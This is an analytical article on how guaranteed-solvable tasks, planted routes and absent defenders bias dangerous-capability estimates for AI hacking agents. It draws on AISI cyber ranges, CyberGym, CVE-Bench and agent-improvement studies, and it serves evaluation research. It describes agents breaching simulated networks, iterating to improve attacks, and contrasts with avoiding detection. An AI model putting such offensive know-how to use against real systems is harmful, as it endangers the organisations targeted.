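# How Guaranteed-Solvable Tasks Bias Estimates of Dangerous AI Capabilities

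## What a guaranteed solution is and why evaluators build one in

A dangerous capability test checks whether an AI model can do something that would cause serious harm. The testers give the model a task, such as breaking into a computer network or fixing a faulty laboratory protocol, along with the tools it needs, and record how far it gets. The model usually works as an agent, meaning it runs commands, reads the results and chooses its next step without human input. The testers use many such records to make a capability estimate, a statement of how well the model could do the dangerous thing outside the test. In most of these tests, the designers have confirmed beforehand that every task has a solution, and that choice can raise or lower the estimate.

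AI companies run such tests on their own models. OpenAI runs them under its Preparedness Framework, a policy for tracking catastrophic risks, and its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* says the results inform decisions about deployment and safety. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tests models from several companies, often before release. According to Ghanem's *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI* (2025), staff have only a short time to learn what they can about a new model and write up the risks. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* covers chemistry and biology, hacking, and autonomous work. The private security firms Crystal Peak Security and Irregular helped build AISI's advanced hacking tasks, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. Irregular's *Introducing SOLVE+* describes the firm's own test suite, which extends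 to stealth and the manipulation of people.

Companies and governments base large decisions on these estimates. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) recounts that when the AI company Anthropic announced its model Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, it considered the model's hacking ability so dangerous that it launched an initiative of more than $100 million to secure critical software. The British government wrote to business leaders about AI-driven attacks, and Wired-Gov's *Government issues open letter to business leaders outlining AI cyber threats* cites AISI's finding that capabilities were doubling every four months, compared with every eight months previously. Underestimating a model's capabilities can lead a company to sell a dangerous model, while overestimating them can keep a useful one off the market or lead defenders to focus on the wrong threat.

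### From a hidden string to a simulated company

The simplest hacking test is the capture-the-flag task, which testers borrowed from a sport played by security enthusiasts. The player connects to a vulnerable server that holds a secret string, the flag, and wins by breaking in and submitting the string. Grading takes one line of code because the scoring program only has to compare two strings. Ghanem lists the format's usual limitations: the target is nearly always a Linux server or a handful of containers (isolated environments that behave like separate machines) that can all connect to one another, there are few false leads, and hardly any tasks model good defensive monitoring.

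A cyber range is a simulated computer network for practising or testing attack and defence, though people use the term loosely. The ten ranges in *Cybersecurity AI Benchmark (CAIBench)* (2025) run in containers and include exercises such as guessing the password of a WordPress site and then gaining administrator rights, which is close to what Ghanem would call a capture-the-flag task. Ghanem reserves the term "cyber range" for a larger network that resembles the systems people worry about, with a layout complicated enough that the attacker has to explore, backtrack and carry a discovery from one part to another.

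AISI's best-known range, "The Last Ones", is one of the larger kind. It simulates a 32-step attack on a corporate network, from first reconnaissance to full takeover, across four subnets and about 20 hosts. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimates that the attack would take a human expert roughly 20 hours, the same figure the institute published in April 2026. The agent begins inside the network but without credentials. It has to find vulnerabilities, steal credentials, move from machine to machine and finally reach a protected database. Ghanem says that AISI starts the agent inside because attackers have many ways to get a foothold, and it wanted to know what a model could do after getting one.

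Experts built the network and arranged its vulnerabilities into a sequence that leads from the starting point to the goal. A planted route is a flaw, or chain of flaws, placed deliberately in this way. Because the builders know the chain, they know that someone who makes all the right moves will succeed. The range therefore has a guaranteed solution, which makes it solvable by construction. The Last Ones is also a static environment, meaning that it does not detect, respond to or adapt to what the model does. It has no active defenders, no defensive tools, and no penalty for actions that would set off alarms in a real company.

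AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* gives the results up to April 2026, and AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* adds those from May. Token budgets, which cap how much text a model can read and write during an attempt, varied between models.

| Model | Attempts and token budget | Complete solutions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 10 up to 10 million | 0 |
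| Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.1 Codex, Claude Opus 4.5 | 15 up to 10 million, 5 up to 100 million | 0 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 10 up to 10 million, 5 up to 100 million | 0 |
| GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 | 10 up to 100 million | 0 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | 10 up to 100 million | 3 |
| GPT-5.5 | 10 up to 100 million | 2, then 3 in the later report |
| Claude Mythos Preview, newer version, May 2026 | 10 up to 100 million | 6 |

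Mythos Preview averaged 22 of the 32 steps in April, against 16 for Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model at the time. Comparisons with the oldest models are less fair, since every model gets further with more tokens and GPT-4o never had more than 10 million. Ten attempts is also a small sample. Three successes fit a true success rate anywhere between about 7% and 65% (the usual 95% interval), so the order of the top entries could easily be luck, but the rise from GPT-4o to Mythos Preview is too large to be.

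A second range, "Cooling Tower", simulates a seven-step attack on an industrial control system. In April, Mythos Preview got stuck in the office-computer part of the network and failed, so the result showed little about its skill with industrial equipment. The newer version of the model solved the range in 3 of 10 attempts. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* reported that by July, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Mythos 5 were nearly completing The Last Ones.

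From the April results, AISI concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended and vulnerable company systems once it had been given access. The institute could not say whether the model would succeed against well-defended systems.

### What a failure is worth

Despite those limits, testers have reasons beyond convenience to guarantee that a task can be solved. The first is that the guarantee helps them learn more from a failure.

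Suppose a strong model solves 80% of solvable tasks and a weak model solves 20%. When a task is guaranteed to be solvable, the weak model is four times as likely to fail as the strong one, so a failure is decent evidence that a model is weak. If the task has only an even chance of being solvable, the weak model fails 90% of the time and the strong one 60%, so the weak model is only 1.5 times as likely to fail. On an impossible task both models always fail, so a failure provides no evidence about which model is stronger.

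Tasks become impossible by accident more often than an outsider might expect. Inspect Cyber's *Configuration Validation*, part of the manual for AISI's own test-building toolkit, describes a change to Kali Linux, an operating system used by hackers and security testers, that made many existing tasks unsolvable. A tester who had not checked would have blamed the model for the failures. To catch such faults, the task's author writes a script that carries out the solution. A function in the toolkit then runs the script in the test environment, without involving a model, and passes the result through the normal scoring program. Any score below perfect points to a fault in the set-up. Inspect Evals' *Cybench*, the manual page for a public set of 40 capture-the-flag challenges, recommends the same check wherever a challenge comes with a solution script.

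The manual also advises authors to keep privileged knowledge out of their scripts. The guarantee depends on this. A script that goes straight to the flag because its author remembers where it is proves that the flag exists and the scoring works, but not that an attacker who starts with only what the model gets could find a way there.

Evaluators also build in a solution because it makes attempts easier to score. A test needs an end state that a program or a person can recognise, and task writers who know the solution know what that state looks like. They can also award partial credit. A score of "22 of 32 steps" on The Last Ones is meaningful only because its builders laid out the 32 steps. Without a known route, experts would have to interpret a long log of each failed attempt. Human comparison times also depend on known solutions, because evaluators can't time an expert completing a task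 that has no solution. AISI reports a time horizon for each model, which is the length of task, measured by how long experts take, that the model completes at a stated success rate. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a time horizon of 16 minutes at 80% success, with a budget of 2.5 million tokens. AISI timed experts on over a third of the tasks behind such figures and estimated the times for the rest.

Controlled conditions also make tests safe and repeatable. In *Measuring Security Without Fooling Ourselves*, Abdelnabi, Hicks and colleagues (2026) criticize fixed security benchmarks and want more testing against live systems. But they concede that live testing gives up protection against harming those systems and the ability to compare results over time and between agents. They propose keeping a stable set of tasks alongside a changing one.

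### Faulty tasks and the direction of error

The best-documented lesson about solvability comes from SWE-bench, a collection of software repair tasks taken from the code-sharing site GitHub. In each task, the model gets a bug report and the code from before the repair, and hidden tests check its fix. Programmers had already fixed every bug, so each task seemed guaranteed to have a solution. OpenAI used SWE-bench to help judge whether its models had reached "Medium" risk for autonomy under its Preparedness Framework.

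The guarantee did not hold for every task. In one, the bug report described a function that ignored one of its settings, but the hidden test required the exact wording of a warning message that the original programmers had chosen in a discussion the model could not see. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) describes how 93 software developers screened 1,699 tasks, with three reviewers per task. OpenAI discarded the 68.3% of tasks in which at least one reviewer found a serious fault and selected 500 of the rest as SWE-bench Verified. GPT-4o, which had solved 16% of the original benchmark, solved 33.2% of the new one.

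Only part of that doubling came from removing impossible tasks. The filter was strict enough to discard sound tasks too, and the new set had a larger share of easy ones. But scores also rose among tasks of similar difficulty, which a shift towards easy tasks would not explain. The faulty tasks had made the model look less capable of autonomous work than it was, and in a safety test, underestimating capability is worse than overestimating it.

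Expert screening left many faulty tasks in SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 of the 500 tasks, those that the company's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs. Engineers found serious faults in 59.4% of them, or about 82 tasks, which is 16% of the full set. Some models had also been trained on the answers. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the auditors considered almost impossible, and in at least one case its written reasoning included information memorized from the software's release notes.

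OpenAI then recommended a successor, SWE-Bench Pro, but later withdrew the recommendation after estimating that about 30% of its tasks were also broken. By then the best models were passing 80.3% of the public tasks, so they must have been passing some of the broken ones. OpenAI found that some tests rejected correct work and others were too thin to catch an incomplete fix, so broken tasks can raise a model's score as well as lower it.

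Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, drew on experience of this kind to write the Agentic Benchmark Checklist. They set two conditions for a sound test. Outcome validity means that a passing grade indicates success at the task, and task validity means that a task is "solvable if and only if the agent possesses the target capability". Task validity fails when a task is impossible, which produces false negatives, or has a shortcut, which produces false positives. Among other things, the checklist calls for verified answers, an automatic solver to demonstrate that the task works, and investigation of odd results, such as agents that keep failing on easy tasks. Seven of the ten well-known benchmarks the team assessed fell short on task validity.

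Their examples include scores that were too low and scores that were too high. In OSWorld, a test of computer use, websites had changed since the tasks were written, which broke 13 of the 46 problems in the Chrome browser section and lowered one agent's score there by 28 percentage points. Unsolvable tasks are easy to grade badly even when they are included on purpose. Some requests in τ-bench, which simulates customer service, were impossible by design, such as changing a non-refundable ticket. The scoring program counted an unchanged database as success, so an agent that did nothing passed 38% of the airline tasks.

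The "if and only if" in the checklist sets two requirements, and a guaranteed solution helps with only one of them, by ensuring that a sufficiently capable agent can pass. Whether a pass demonstrates the capability in question depends on the capability. If the testers want to know whether a model can exploit a flaw that is certainly there, the guarantee doesn't make a pass less informative. But an intruder in a real network doesn't know whether there is a way through, and has to find out or give up at a sensible point.

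### Three separate features

The Last Ones has a guaranteed solution, a planted route and no opponent. These features often occur together, but each is a separate design choice with its own effect on the capability estimate.

A task has a guaranteed solution when its evaluators have confirmed that it can be solved. They don't need to have planted a flaw themselves. In CyberGym, a benchmark that Abdelnabi and colleagues discuss, agents must reproduce 1,507 vulnerabilities from real software. Programmers introduced these flaws by accident and other people found them, so the evaluators know that each task has a solution.

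Builders plant a route by choosing the target's flaws and placing them so that each leads to the next. The resulting network may be more orderly than one that developed over years of neglect, and its clues may be more likely to be there for a reason. Builders can skip this step, as AISI did with the later range described in its *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026).

A tester could keep the planted route and still add a live defender, a person or program that watches the network and acts against the intruder. The route would exist at the start, but the defender might close it before the model reached the end. Ghanem said in 2025 that a model's ability to avoid getting caught was probably the first thing to check in judging this kind of risk, and that the people with the skills to build realistic ranges were mostly busy defending real networks. AISI's ranges still had no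 defenders in July 2026, so an agent in The Last Ones could scan every machine noisily with no penalty beyond the tokens it used.

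## Working out the direction and size of the bias

In AISI's test, the newer version of Claude Mythos Preview solved The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts, on a network with a guaranteed way through and no defender. Estimating the danger to a real company requires the model's chance of success without those two conditions, which the test can't provide.

Let s be the benchmark success rate, q the share of real targets with a route that an attacker could find, and d the chance that a defender stops an attack that would otherwise have worked. The chance of breaking into a randomly chosen target is then:

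q × s × (1 − d)

Suppose that s is 0.6, that one target in five has a findable route (q = 0.2) and that defenders stop half of all attacks that would otherwise succeed (d = 0.5). The chance of success is then 0.2 × 0.6 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.06, a tenth of the benchmark score. Only the value of s comes from a real test, and the other two are illustrative. The Last Ones in effect sets q to 1 and d to 0, the best possible values for the attacker.

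Running the range more often would narrow the estimate only a little. Six successes in ten attempts are consistent with a true success rate anywhere from about 26% to 88%, which moves the result from 0.03 to 0.09. The result varies far more, from 0.006 to 0.24, as the share of targets with a findable route goes from 2% to 80%. Most of the uncertainty in this example is therefore about real networks, which the benchmark doesn't sample.

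The formula also assumes that real routes are about as hard to find as the planted one, and that the three numbers can be set separately. In practice the numbers are linked. Noisy scanning helps an agent in a static environment but would make a defender more likely to catch it. A company's own staff are also most likely to have already closed the easy routes. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) handles such links by dividing an attack into stages and asking experts for the chance of success at each stage, given success at the one before. Multiplying those chances gives the probability that the whole attack works. The model uses benchmark scores as indicators that shift the experts' probabilities, so it doesn't treat a score of 0.6 as a 60% chance of success.

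### One target or fifty

A criminal gang often doesn't care which company it breaks into. If it tries 50 independent targets, each with a 0.06 chance of success, the chance that every attempt fails is 0.94^50, or about 0.05. The gang therefore has about a 0.95 chance of breaking into at least one target, and on average it breaks into three.

So the direction of the bias depends on the question. The score of 0.6 is ten times too high as an estimate of the danger to one particular company, but too low as an estimate of the chance that a gang with a long list of targets gets into at least one of them. In this example, that chance reaches 0.6 at about 15 targets.

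The chance of at least one success depends heavily on whether the targets are independent. Suppose all 50 run the same product, set up in the same way, so that either all of them have the route or none do. Four times out of five the gang gets nothing, however many targets it tries, and the chance of at least one success falls from 0.95 to about 0.20. The average is still three break-ins, but there are about 15 if the route exists and none if it doesn't. If the 50 targets used ten different products, five targets to each, the chance of at least one success would be about 0.84. Shared flaws make it less likely that any break-in happens but more likely that many organisations are broken into together, which may be the outcome a government fears most.

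Attackers can also choose their targets. A gang that scans the internet for machines running a software version with a published flaw raises q close to 1 before it attacks. A guaranteed solution is fairly realistic for that kind of attack, and the main thing the test lacks is a defender.

### Searching when an answer certainly exists

A guaranteed solution also changes how long it makes sense to keep looking. With the same numbers but no defender, the chance that a route exists is 0.20 before the search. The model misses an existing route 40% of the time, so the chance that a route exists and the model misses it is 0.20 × 0.40 = 0.08. The chance that no route exists is 0.80. After one failed search, the chance that a route exists is 0.08 ÷ (0.08 + 0.80), or about 0.09. After a second failure it is about 0.04, if the second search is as likely as the first to find an existing route.

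In the test, the chance that a route exists stays at 1 after any number of failures, which makes persistence much more worthwhile than it would be against real targets. Suppose a break-in is worth ten times what a search costs. Searching a fresh real target then returns 1.2 times its cost on average, but searching it again after a failure returns only 0.55 times its cost, so a sensible attacker would move on. In the test, every further search returns six times its cost on average. An agent that never gives up will therefore score well in the test, even though it could waste a lot of money on real targets.

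Repeated failure on a solvable task is a sign that the model lacks the skill to solve it, so the chance that the next search works can fall even though a route certainly exists. But as long as that chance is above zero and there is no penalty for using tokens up to the cap, the model loses nothing in the test by continuing. Evaluators sometimes build this persistence into the agent. In *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents*, Wei, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) tested a hacking agent on capture-the-flag tasks and removed the tool that let it give up, to encourage deeper engagement with each task.

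Evaluators who know the answer can also tell the model when it has answered correctly. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) measured how much this helps by letting six models submit repeated answers on five benchmarks covering software, mathematics, medicine and general expert knowledge. In one condition, they told the model whether each answer was correct. In the other, they told it only that its answer had been saved, and counted the task as solved if any submission was correct. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard expert questions, resubmitting added 25.2 percentage points with feedback and 9.3 without it. On SWE-Bench Pro's repair tasks, it added 16.0 points with feedback and 12.7 without. On the other three benchmarks, feedback made no significant difference to whether models eventually succeeded.

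AISI's hacking tests used only the version with feedback, so they don't show how much the feedback affected the results. It may not have distorted them much. Wei and colleagues point out that an attacker usually knows when an attack has worked, because it gives them access or data they didn't have before. But an attacker on a real network gets no signal that there is nothing to find.

### False reports when flaws are rare

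The same guarantee can make a model's reports look more trustworthy than they are. Take a model that flags 80% of flawed programs and 10% of sound ones as flawed. If every program in the test has a flaw, every report is correct, and the model's precision (the share of its reports that are true) is 100%.

If the same model reviews 1,000 programs, ten of which have a flaw, it finds eight of the ten and also flags 99 of the 990 sound programs. Only 8 of its 107 reports are true, so its precision is about 7.5%. For half of its reports to be true when flaws are this rare, its false-alarm rate would have to be about 0.8% instead of 10%.

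A test made up only of flawed programs can't measure a model's false-alarm rate, because it has no sound programs for the model to flag by mistake. A model that called every program flawed would get perfect marks for both detection and precision. Evaluators have begun to add sound programs to their tests.

How much false reports matter depends on who has to check them. An attacker can often run the attack and see whether it works, so a false report wastes some tokens and perhaps creates some noise on the network. A volunteer who maintains free software may have to read all 107 reports. Low precision therefore reduces a model's value for defence, or for any work where checking is slow, more than it limits the harm a patient attacker could do with it.

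### Clear cases and healthy volunteers

Medical researchers have studied a related problem, called spectrum bias, for decades. The easy way to evaluate a diagnostic test is to compare patients who certainly have the disease with a separate group of healthy people. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* describes the patients in such studies as "the sickest of the sick" and the controls as the "healthiest of the healthy". These studies leave out the people a doctor is unsure about, such as those with early disease or with another illness that looks similar, so the test seems more accurate than it would in a clinic.

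In a 1999 JAMA paper, Lijmer and colleagues estimated the size of this bias by comparing 218 evaluations of diagnostic tests from 184 studies. They used the diagnostic odds ratio, which is the odds of a positive result among people with the disease divided by the odds among people without it. The ratios were 3.0 times as high in studies with a separate control group as in studies of ordinary clinical patients, with a 95% confidence interval from 2.0 to 4.5. If a test really detects 80% of cases with 10% false alarms, tripling the ratio while holding false alarms steady would raise its apparent detection rate only to 92%.

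A larger analysis in 2006 covered 487 studies from a different set of reviews. It put the ratio for studies of severe cases and healthy controls at 4.9, but only five studies used that design, and the interval ran from 0.6 to 37, so there may have been no inflation. The inflation was severe for a laboratory test for bacterial infection and much smaller for a questionnaire about alcohol. The analysis also found a bias in the other direction. Studies that chose patients because a doctor had referred them for the test, rather than because of their symptoms, reported ratios half as high.

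The inflation also does not always appear. *Diagnostic performance of Xpert-based assays for spinal tuberculosis* found that overall accuracy barely changed when four studies with obvious control-group designs were excluded. However, only five studies remained, and their estimate of the share of cases detected ranged from 59% to 92%, so a moderate bias could have gone unnoticed. The medical studies support the general concern about testing on clear cases, but they do not provide a multiplier that AI evaluators could use.

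The comparison with medical testing fails in several ways. A medical study with healthy controls can measure false alarms, but many hacking tests can't because they contain only the equivalent of sick patients. Doctors can usually find out who was ill with a better test or by waiting, whereas nobody can certify that a large network has no way in. A security team may also react to an intruder, while a tumour doesn't react to a scan. Telling an AI model that a solution exists may make it search harder, but a blood test runs once, even if every sample is known to come from a patient. Finally, spectrum bias comes from cases that are too easy, whereas benchmark designers often look for difficult tasks because easy ones no longer separate the best models. A benchmark can guarantee a solution and still be harder than most of what an attacker would meet.

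### Biases in both directions

The table lists the main ways in which tests with guaranteed solutions can mislead, and the conditions under which each matters less.

| Feature of the test | Effect on the capability estimate | When it matters less |
|---|---|---|
| Every target has a route | Too high | The attacker picks targets already known to be flawed |
| Nobody defends the target | Too high | The real target has no monitoring either |
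| Every item has a flaw | False reports go unmeasured | Each report is cheap to check |
| The solutions are public | Too high | The tasks are newer than the model's training data |
| The model learns when it is right | Too high | A real attack gives the same signal |
| Only one route earns credit | Too low | Any path to the goal earns credit |
| The token budget runs out early | Too low | Success levels off before the cap |
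| People had to solve the tasks first | Too low | The best models still fail many of them |
| The evaluators use one fixed agent | Too low | The attacker gets only one attempt |

Public solutions are a side effect of guaranteeing that tasks are solvable, since many benchmarks reuse old competition problems that players have already solved and written up. According to an analysis cited in *SWE-Test* (2026), one leading model had a leaked-solution rate of about 14% on InterCode CTF, a set of beginner hacking tasks, because the benchmark is old and was likely in the training data.

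*SWE-Test* also describes how scores can come out too low. In CyberGym, an agent earns credit only for reproducing the task's specific flaw. It gets nothing for finding a different flaw in the same program, even though that flaw would be just as useful to a real attacker. *Benchmarking Open-Ended Vulnerability Discovery in Windows Kernel Binaries* (2026) mentions benchmarks that credit only bugs that break author-written checks.

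Those other flaws do exist. *MobileCybench* (2026) used 13 open-source mobile applications as test targets, and building and running the benchmark uncovered 23 previously unreported vulnerabilities. In *AgentCyberRange* (2026), a set of simulated networks, models also found vulnerabilities that weren't on the benchmark's list. Suppose a target has five separate routes in, and a model has an independent 20% chance of finding each. The model has a 67% chance of getting in, but it would score 20% if only one route counted. Capture-the-flag tasks mostly avoid this problem because any route to the flag earns the point.

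### Abilities beyond the task's author

To guarantee that a task can be solved, someone usually has to solve it first. If people do this, the set contains no task too hard for a person, and a model that solves every task scores 100% whether it barely succeeded or could have solved much harder ones.

Models have been reaching that ceiling quickly. No model could complete AISI's expert-level capture-the-flag tasks before April 2025, and a year later Mythos Preview succeeded on them 73% of the time. *Benchmarking Open-Ended Vulnerability Discovery in Windows Kernel Binaries* reports that Anthropic has dropped CyberGym from its system card (the document it publishes about a model's abilities and risks) because the benchmark no longer distinguishes between the company's models.

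AISI has also described a case from a real multi-user computer system. A model used less than £150 of tokens to find a chain of five steps that would let an ordinary user reach other people's data and running programs. AISI's engineers could follow the chain once they saw it, but thought a routine review would probably have missed it. An engineer planting a route in a range might never have thought of it either.

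This case also affects the formula, because q, the share of targets with a findable route, depends on who is looking and rises as models get better. Anyone who had estimated q by asking human reviewers to look for routes would probably have counted that system as safe. A value of q taken from last year's security audits may therefore be too low for this year's models. The more secure range that AISI reported on in December 2026 is further evidence of this, since two OpenAI models solved it by routes that nobody had deliberately planted.

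### Budgets that stop too soon

A model can also fail a solvable task because the evaluators stopped it. McFadyen and colleagues measured how success grew with the token budget on 71 of AISI's capture-the-flag tasks, allowing up to 50 million tokens per attempt. All ten models were still improving at the cap. The researchers counted a model as still improving if, at the growth rate observed at the cap, a tenfold larger budget would add at least one percentage point. This is a low bar, so the result shows that the limit is higher but not how much higher.

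Three of the five models examined on The Last Ones were still improving at the cap of 100 million tokens. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had levelled off, apparently because it had reached the limit of its ability. The newer version of Mythos Preview had also levelled off, but after completing most of the steps. In April, AISI had found the earlier version still improving at the same cap.

Larger token budgets help more on some benchmarks than on others. On FrontierMath, a set of difficult mathematics problems, going from the usual 1 million tokens to 10 million added about 12 percentage points on average, with large differences between models. On SWE-Bench Pro, nearly doubling an already large budget added only 0.3 points. Newer models generally scored higher and solved harder tasks at large budgets, so a fixed cap can hide more of a new model's ability than an old one's and make progress look slower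 than it is. However, a published score can overstate what an attacker with little money could do with the model, because they may never be able to afford the budget used to reach it.

### Attackers who improve their agents

Most evaluators test a model with one agent set-up, meaning one set of instructions, tools and rules for how the model proceeds. Wei and colleagues argue that this underestimates attackers, who can change the set-up until it works. They identify five ways to do so without outside help:

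- running the agent many times on the same task
- allowing it more steps in each run
- having the model rewrite its instructions after each failure
- training the model on its own successful runs
- having the model redesign the procedure that the agent follows

They tried all five methods on InterCode CTF, using a fairly small open model, Qwen2.5-32B-Coder-Instruct. They first discarded 10 of the benchmark's 100 tasks as broken, seven because they relied on servers that no longer worked. They used 54 of the remaining tasks to improve the agent and 36 to test it. The basic agent solved 58% of the test tasks on an average single run. Given eight hours on an H100, a specialised AI chip, which cost less than $36, the best method raised this to over 81%, a relative improvement of more than 40%.

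In the best method, the model wrote down after each failure what to stop doing and what to try next, and this advice went into the prompt for the next attempt. After ten rounds, the average number of unsolved tasks had dropped from 16.2 to 6.7. Running the agent ten times without the advice reduced it from 15.1 to 7.3, so most of the gain came from having more attempts, and the advice added a little.

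That matters because an attacker can't always try again. Wei and colleagues distinguish targets that an attacker can reset or copy, such as a program on the attacker's own computer, from targets that keep a record of what has happened, such as a login page that locks an account after several wrong passwords. The gain of more than 40% applies to the first kind. On the second kind they allow the attacker a single run, and giving the agent more than 40 steps in that run brought no further gain. An attacker can partly get around this by building a copy of the target and practising on it, but training the agent or redesigning its procedure uses much more of a small computing budget.

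They advise evaluators to increase the number of attempts and steps until the score stops rising, and to show that it has stopped. This is a good rule for measuring s, and it makes evaluators less likely to mistake a badly configured agent for a weak model. It is less certain that other models and tasks would show a gain of the same size, since theirs came from one small model on tasks written for high-school students. Every task also had a flag to find and a checker that confirmed each success.

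Raising the agent's success rate, s, can't by itself close the gap between the score and the risk to a single target. In the example at the start of this section, raising s from 0.6 to 1 would increase the chance of a break-in from 0.06 to 0.10, because four out of five targets would still have no findable route and defenders would still stop half of the attacks on the rest. An agent that finds routes its predecessors missed or learns to avoid detection is a larger danger. Such an agent would change q or d, and InterCode CTF results give no information about either, because every task has a solution and nobody is watching.

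## Checking what a cyber task tells the model before it starts

The success rate on a hacking benchmark depends partly on what the evaluators tell the model. *On the Reliability of CyberGym Evaluation* (2026) prints a full prompt for CyberGym, a benchmark in which agents reproduce known flaws in real software. The agent gets the source code of a vulnerable program, a written description of the flaw, and a script that it can use any number of times to run an input and see whether the program crashes. The evaluators therefore tell the agent, before it reads any code, that a flaw exists, roughly what it is, and how to check whether an input causes a crash.

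To find out how much of a score comes from such hints, evaluators can start by listing what they give the model:

- that a flaw exists
- where it is, such as the file, function, web address or machine
- what type of flaw it is
- an input that triggers it
- what success looks like, and whether the model learns that it has succeeded

They then run the benchmark with every hint, withhold one, and run it again with the same model, tools and token budget. The fall in the success rate shows how much the hint helped that model at that budget.

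Hints overlap, so removing them one at a time can understate how much they help. A patch (the code change that fixes a flaw) usually shows both where the flaw is and what type it is. If the model has the patch and a description, removing either one may not change the score, but removing both could lower it sharply. Evaluators should therefore also test each hint on its own. With five hints, that means 12 runs of the benchmark in total: one with every hint, one with none, five with one hint missing, and five with only one hint. Testing every combination would take 32 runs.

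Evaluators will find it hardest to withhold the fact that a flaw exists, because an agent told to find one will tend to assume it is there. They have to mix patched code in with the vulnerable code and tell the agent that some targets may have no flaw.

### Descriptions of the flaw

*CyberGym* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) uses 1,507 flaws that Google's automated testing service found in 188 open-source projects. It defines four levels of information, each adding to the one before.

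| Level | What the agent gets | Situation it imitates |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The vulnerable code | Searching for an unknown flaw |
| 1 | Also a description of the flaw | Working from a published notice |
| 2 | Also a record of where the program crashed | Working from a detailed bug report |
| 3 | Also the patch and the repaired code | Attacking systems whose owners have not yet installed the fix |

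An agent running GPT-4.1 reproduced 9.4% of the flaws at Level 1, with the description, and 3.5% at Level 0, without it, a drop of more than 60%. A small part of that drop comes from the scoring. CyberGym credits only the task's own flaw, and at Level 0 the agent found slightly more of the other flaws because it had no particular one to look for.

The descriptions also typically give the flaw's approximate location, type and cause. Wang and colleagues discarded flaws whose original repair notes were too vague to provide these details. In one task, the description named the faulty function in an image-processing program and stated that the flaw appeared when a certain block of data was shorter than five bytes. The agent searched the code for the function's name, found a sample image in the right format, and built a damaged version of it. Its second attempt crashed the program. The agent still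 had to work out the file format, but it didn't have to search a large program for suspicious code.

Earlier results showed a much larger effect. According to *xOffense* (2025), Fang and colleagues found that GPT-4 could exploit 13 of 15 known flaws (87%) when it had their entries from CVE, the public catalogue of vulnerabilities, but only one (7%) without them. That gap is too large to be luck, although 15 flaws are too few to draw broad conclusions about software in general.

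*CVE-Bench* (Zhu, Kellermann and colleagues, 2025) ran a similar comparison on 40 critical flaws in web applications. It tested three agents, all running GPT-4o, with and without the description from the US government's National Vulnerability Database. The size of the effect is unclear because the published figures conflict. The results section gives success rates of up to 13% without the description and 25% with it, but the introduction gives 13% as the best rate with it. *CyberEvolver* (2026), which collects results on the benchmark over time, lists at most 10% without the description and 12.5% with it. The gap is therefore somewhere between one and five of the 40 tasks, and even a gap of five could easily be due to chance.

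One of the three agents, AutoGPT, did better without the description when it had five attempts. Zhu and colleagues read its logs and found that it had exploited easier flaws than the ones described. In a payroll application, for example, the description covered a flaw on an internal page, but the agent got in through the login form. This counted as a success because CVE-Bench accepts any of eight kinds of damage, but it would have failed under CyberGym's scoring. Whether a hint raises or lowers a score can therefore depend on the scoring rule.

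Even without the description, the instructions gave CVE-Bench agents the application's address and listed the eight kinds of attack that would count, such as reading a secret database table or logging in as the administrator. The comparison therefore measures how much the published description helps an agent that already has a list of goals.

Guidance can also come as a series of questions. In 2024, *Cybench*, the set of 40 capture-the-flag challenges, could be run with or without subtasks. In one challenge's subtasks, the model had to identify the file with the account credentials, then the file with a flaw in the one-time-password check, then the vulnerable operator in `google2fa.php`. GPT-4o failed to identify the file with the flaw, but the next question included its name, and the model went on to get the flag. The final subtask is the same as the unguided task, so evaluators can compare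 the two scores directly, but they can't tell from the comparison which questions helped.

Scores with and without hints need to come from the same experiment to be comparable. Inspect Evals' *CyberGym* reports that GPT-4.1 reproduced 11.6% of the flaws in a May 2026 rerun of Level 1, against 9.4% in the original. Changing the agent can change the score far more. Tencent (2026) reported 84.0% at Level 1 for its own multi-agent system running GLM-5.1, while the model's developer, Zhipu AI, had reported 68.7% for the same model running in Claude Code. That difference of 15.3 percentage points is larger than the effect of withholding the description from GPT-4.1. An evaluator who compared a hinted score from one company with an unhinted score from another could mistake a better agent for a model that didn't need hints.

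### Knowing where to look

Telling an agent where a flaw is seems to help more than telling it what type of flaw it is. *AgentCyberRange* tested this on 110 flaws in 15 real web applications. The agent got only the application's address, the address and a list of vulnerable pages, or both of these plus the type of flaw on each page. Naming the pages raised success by as much as 21.8 percentage points, while adding the type brought smaller and less consistent gains. GPT-5.5, the best model in the test, solved 16.1% of the tasks with the address alone and 33.0% with more concrete hints.

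The failures support the same conclusion. GPT-5.5 found 35% of the flaws that were two steps into an application, such as logging in and then opening a page, but only 11% of those six steps in. An agent can't attack a faulty page it never reaches, however skilled it is.

In the benchmark's simulated company networks, a map of the network helped several agents very little. Hints about particular weaknesses, including leaked passwords and the catalogue numbers of known flaws, helped more, and raised GPT-5.5's score from 31.7% to 46.3%. Of the networks' 156 machines, 113 were decoys that played no part in the intended attack, and the agents wasted many steps on machines with no weakness. Enough decoys can make the flaws hard to locate even when the network was built with a route for the attacker.

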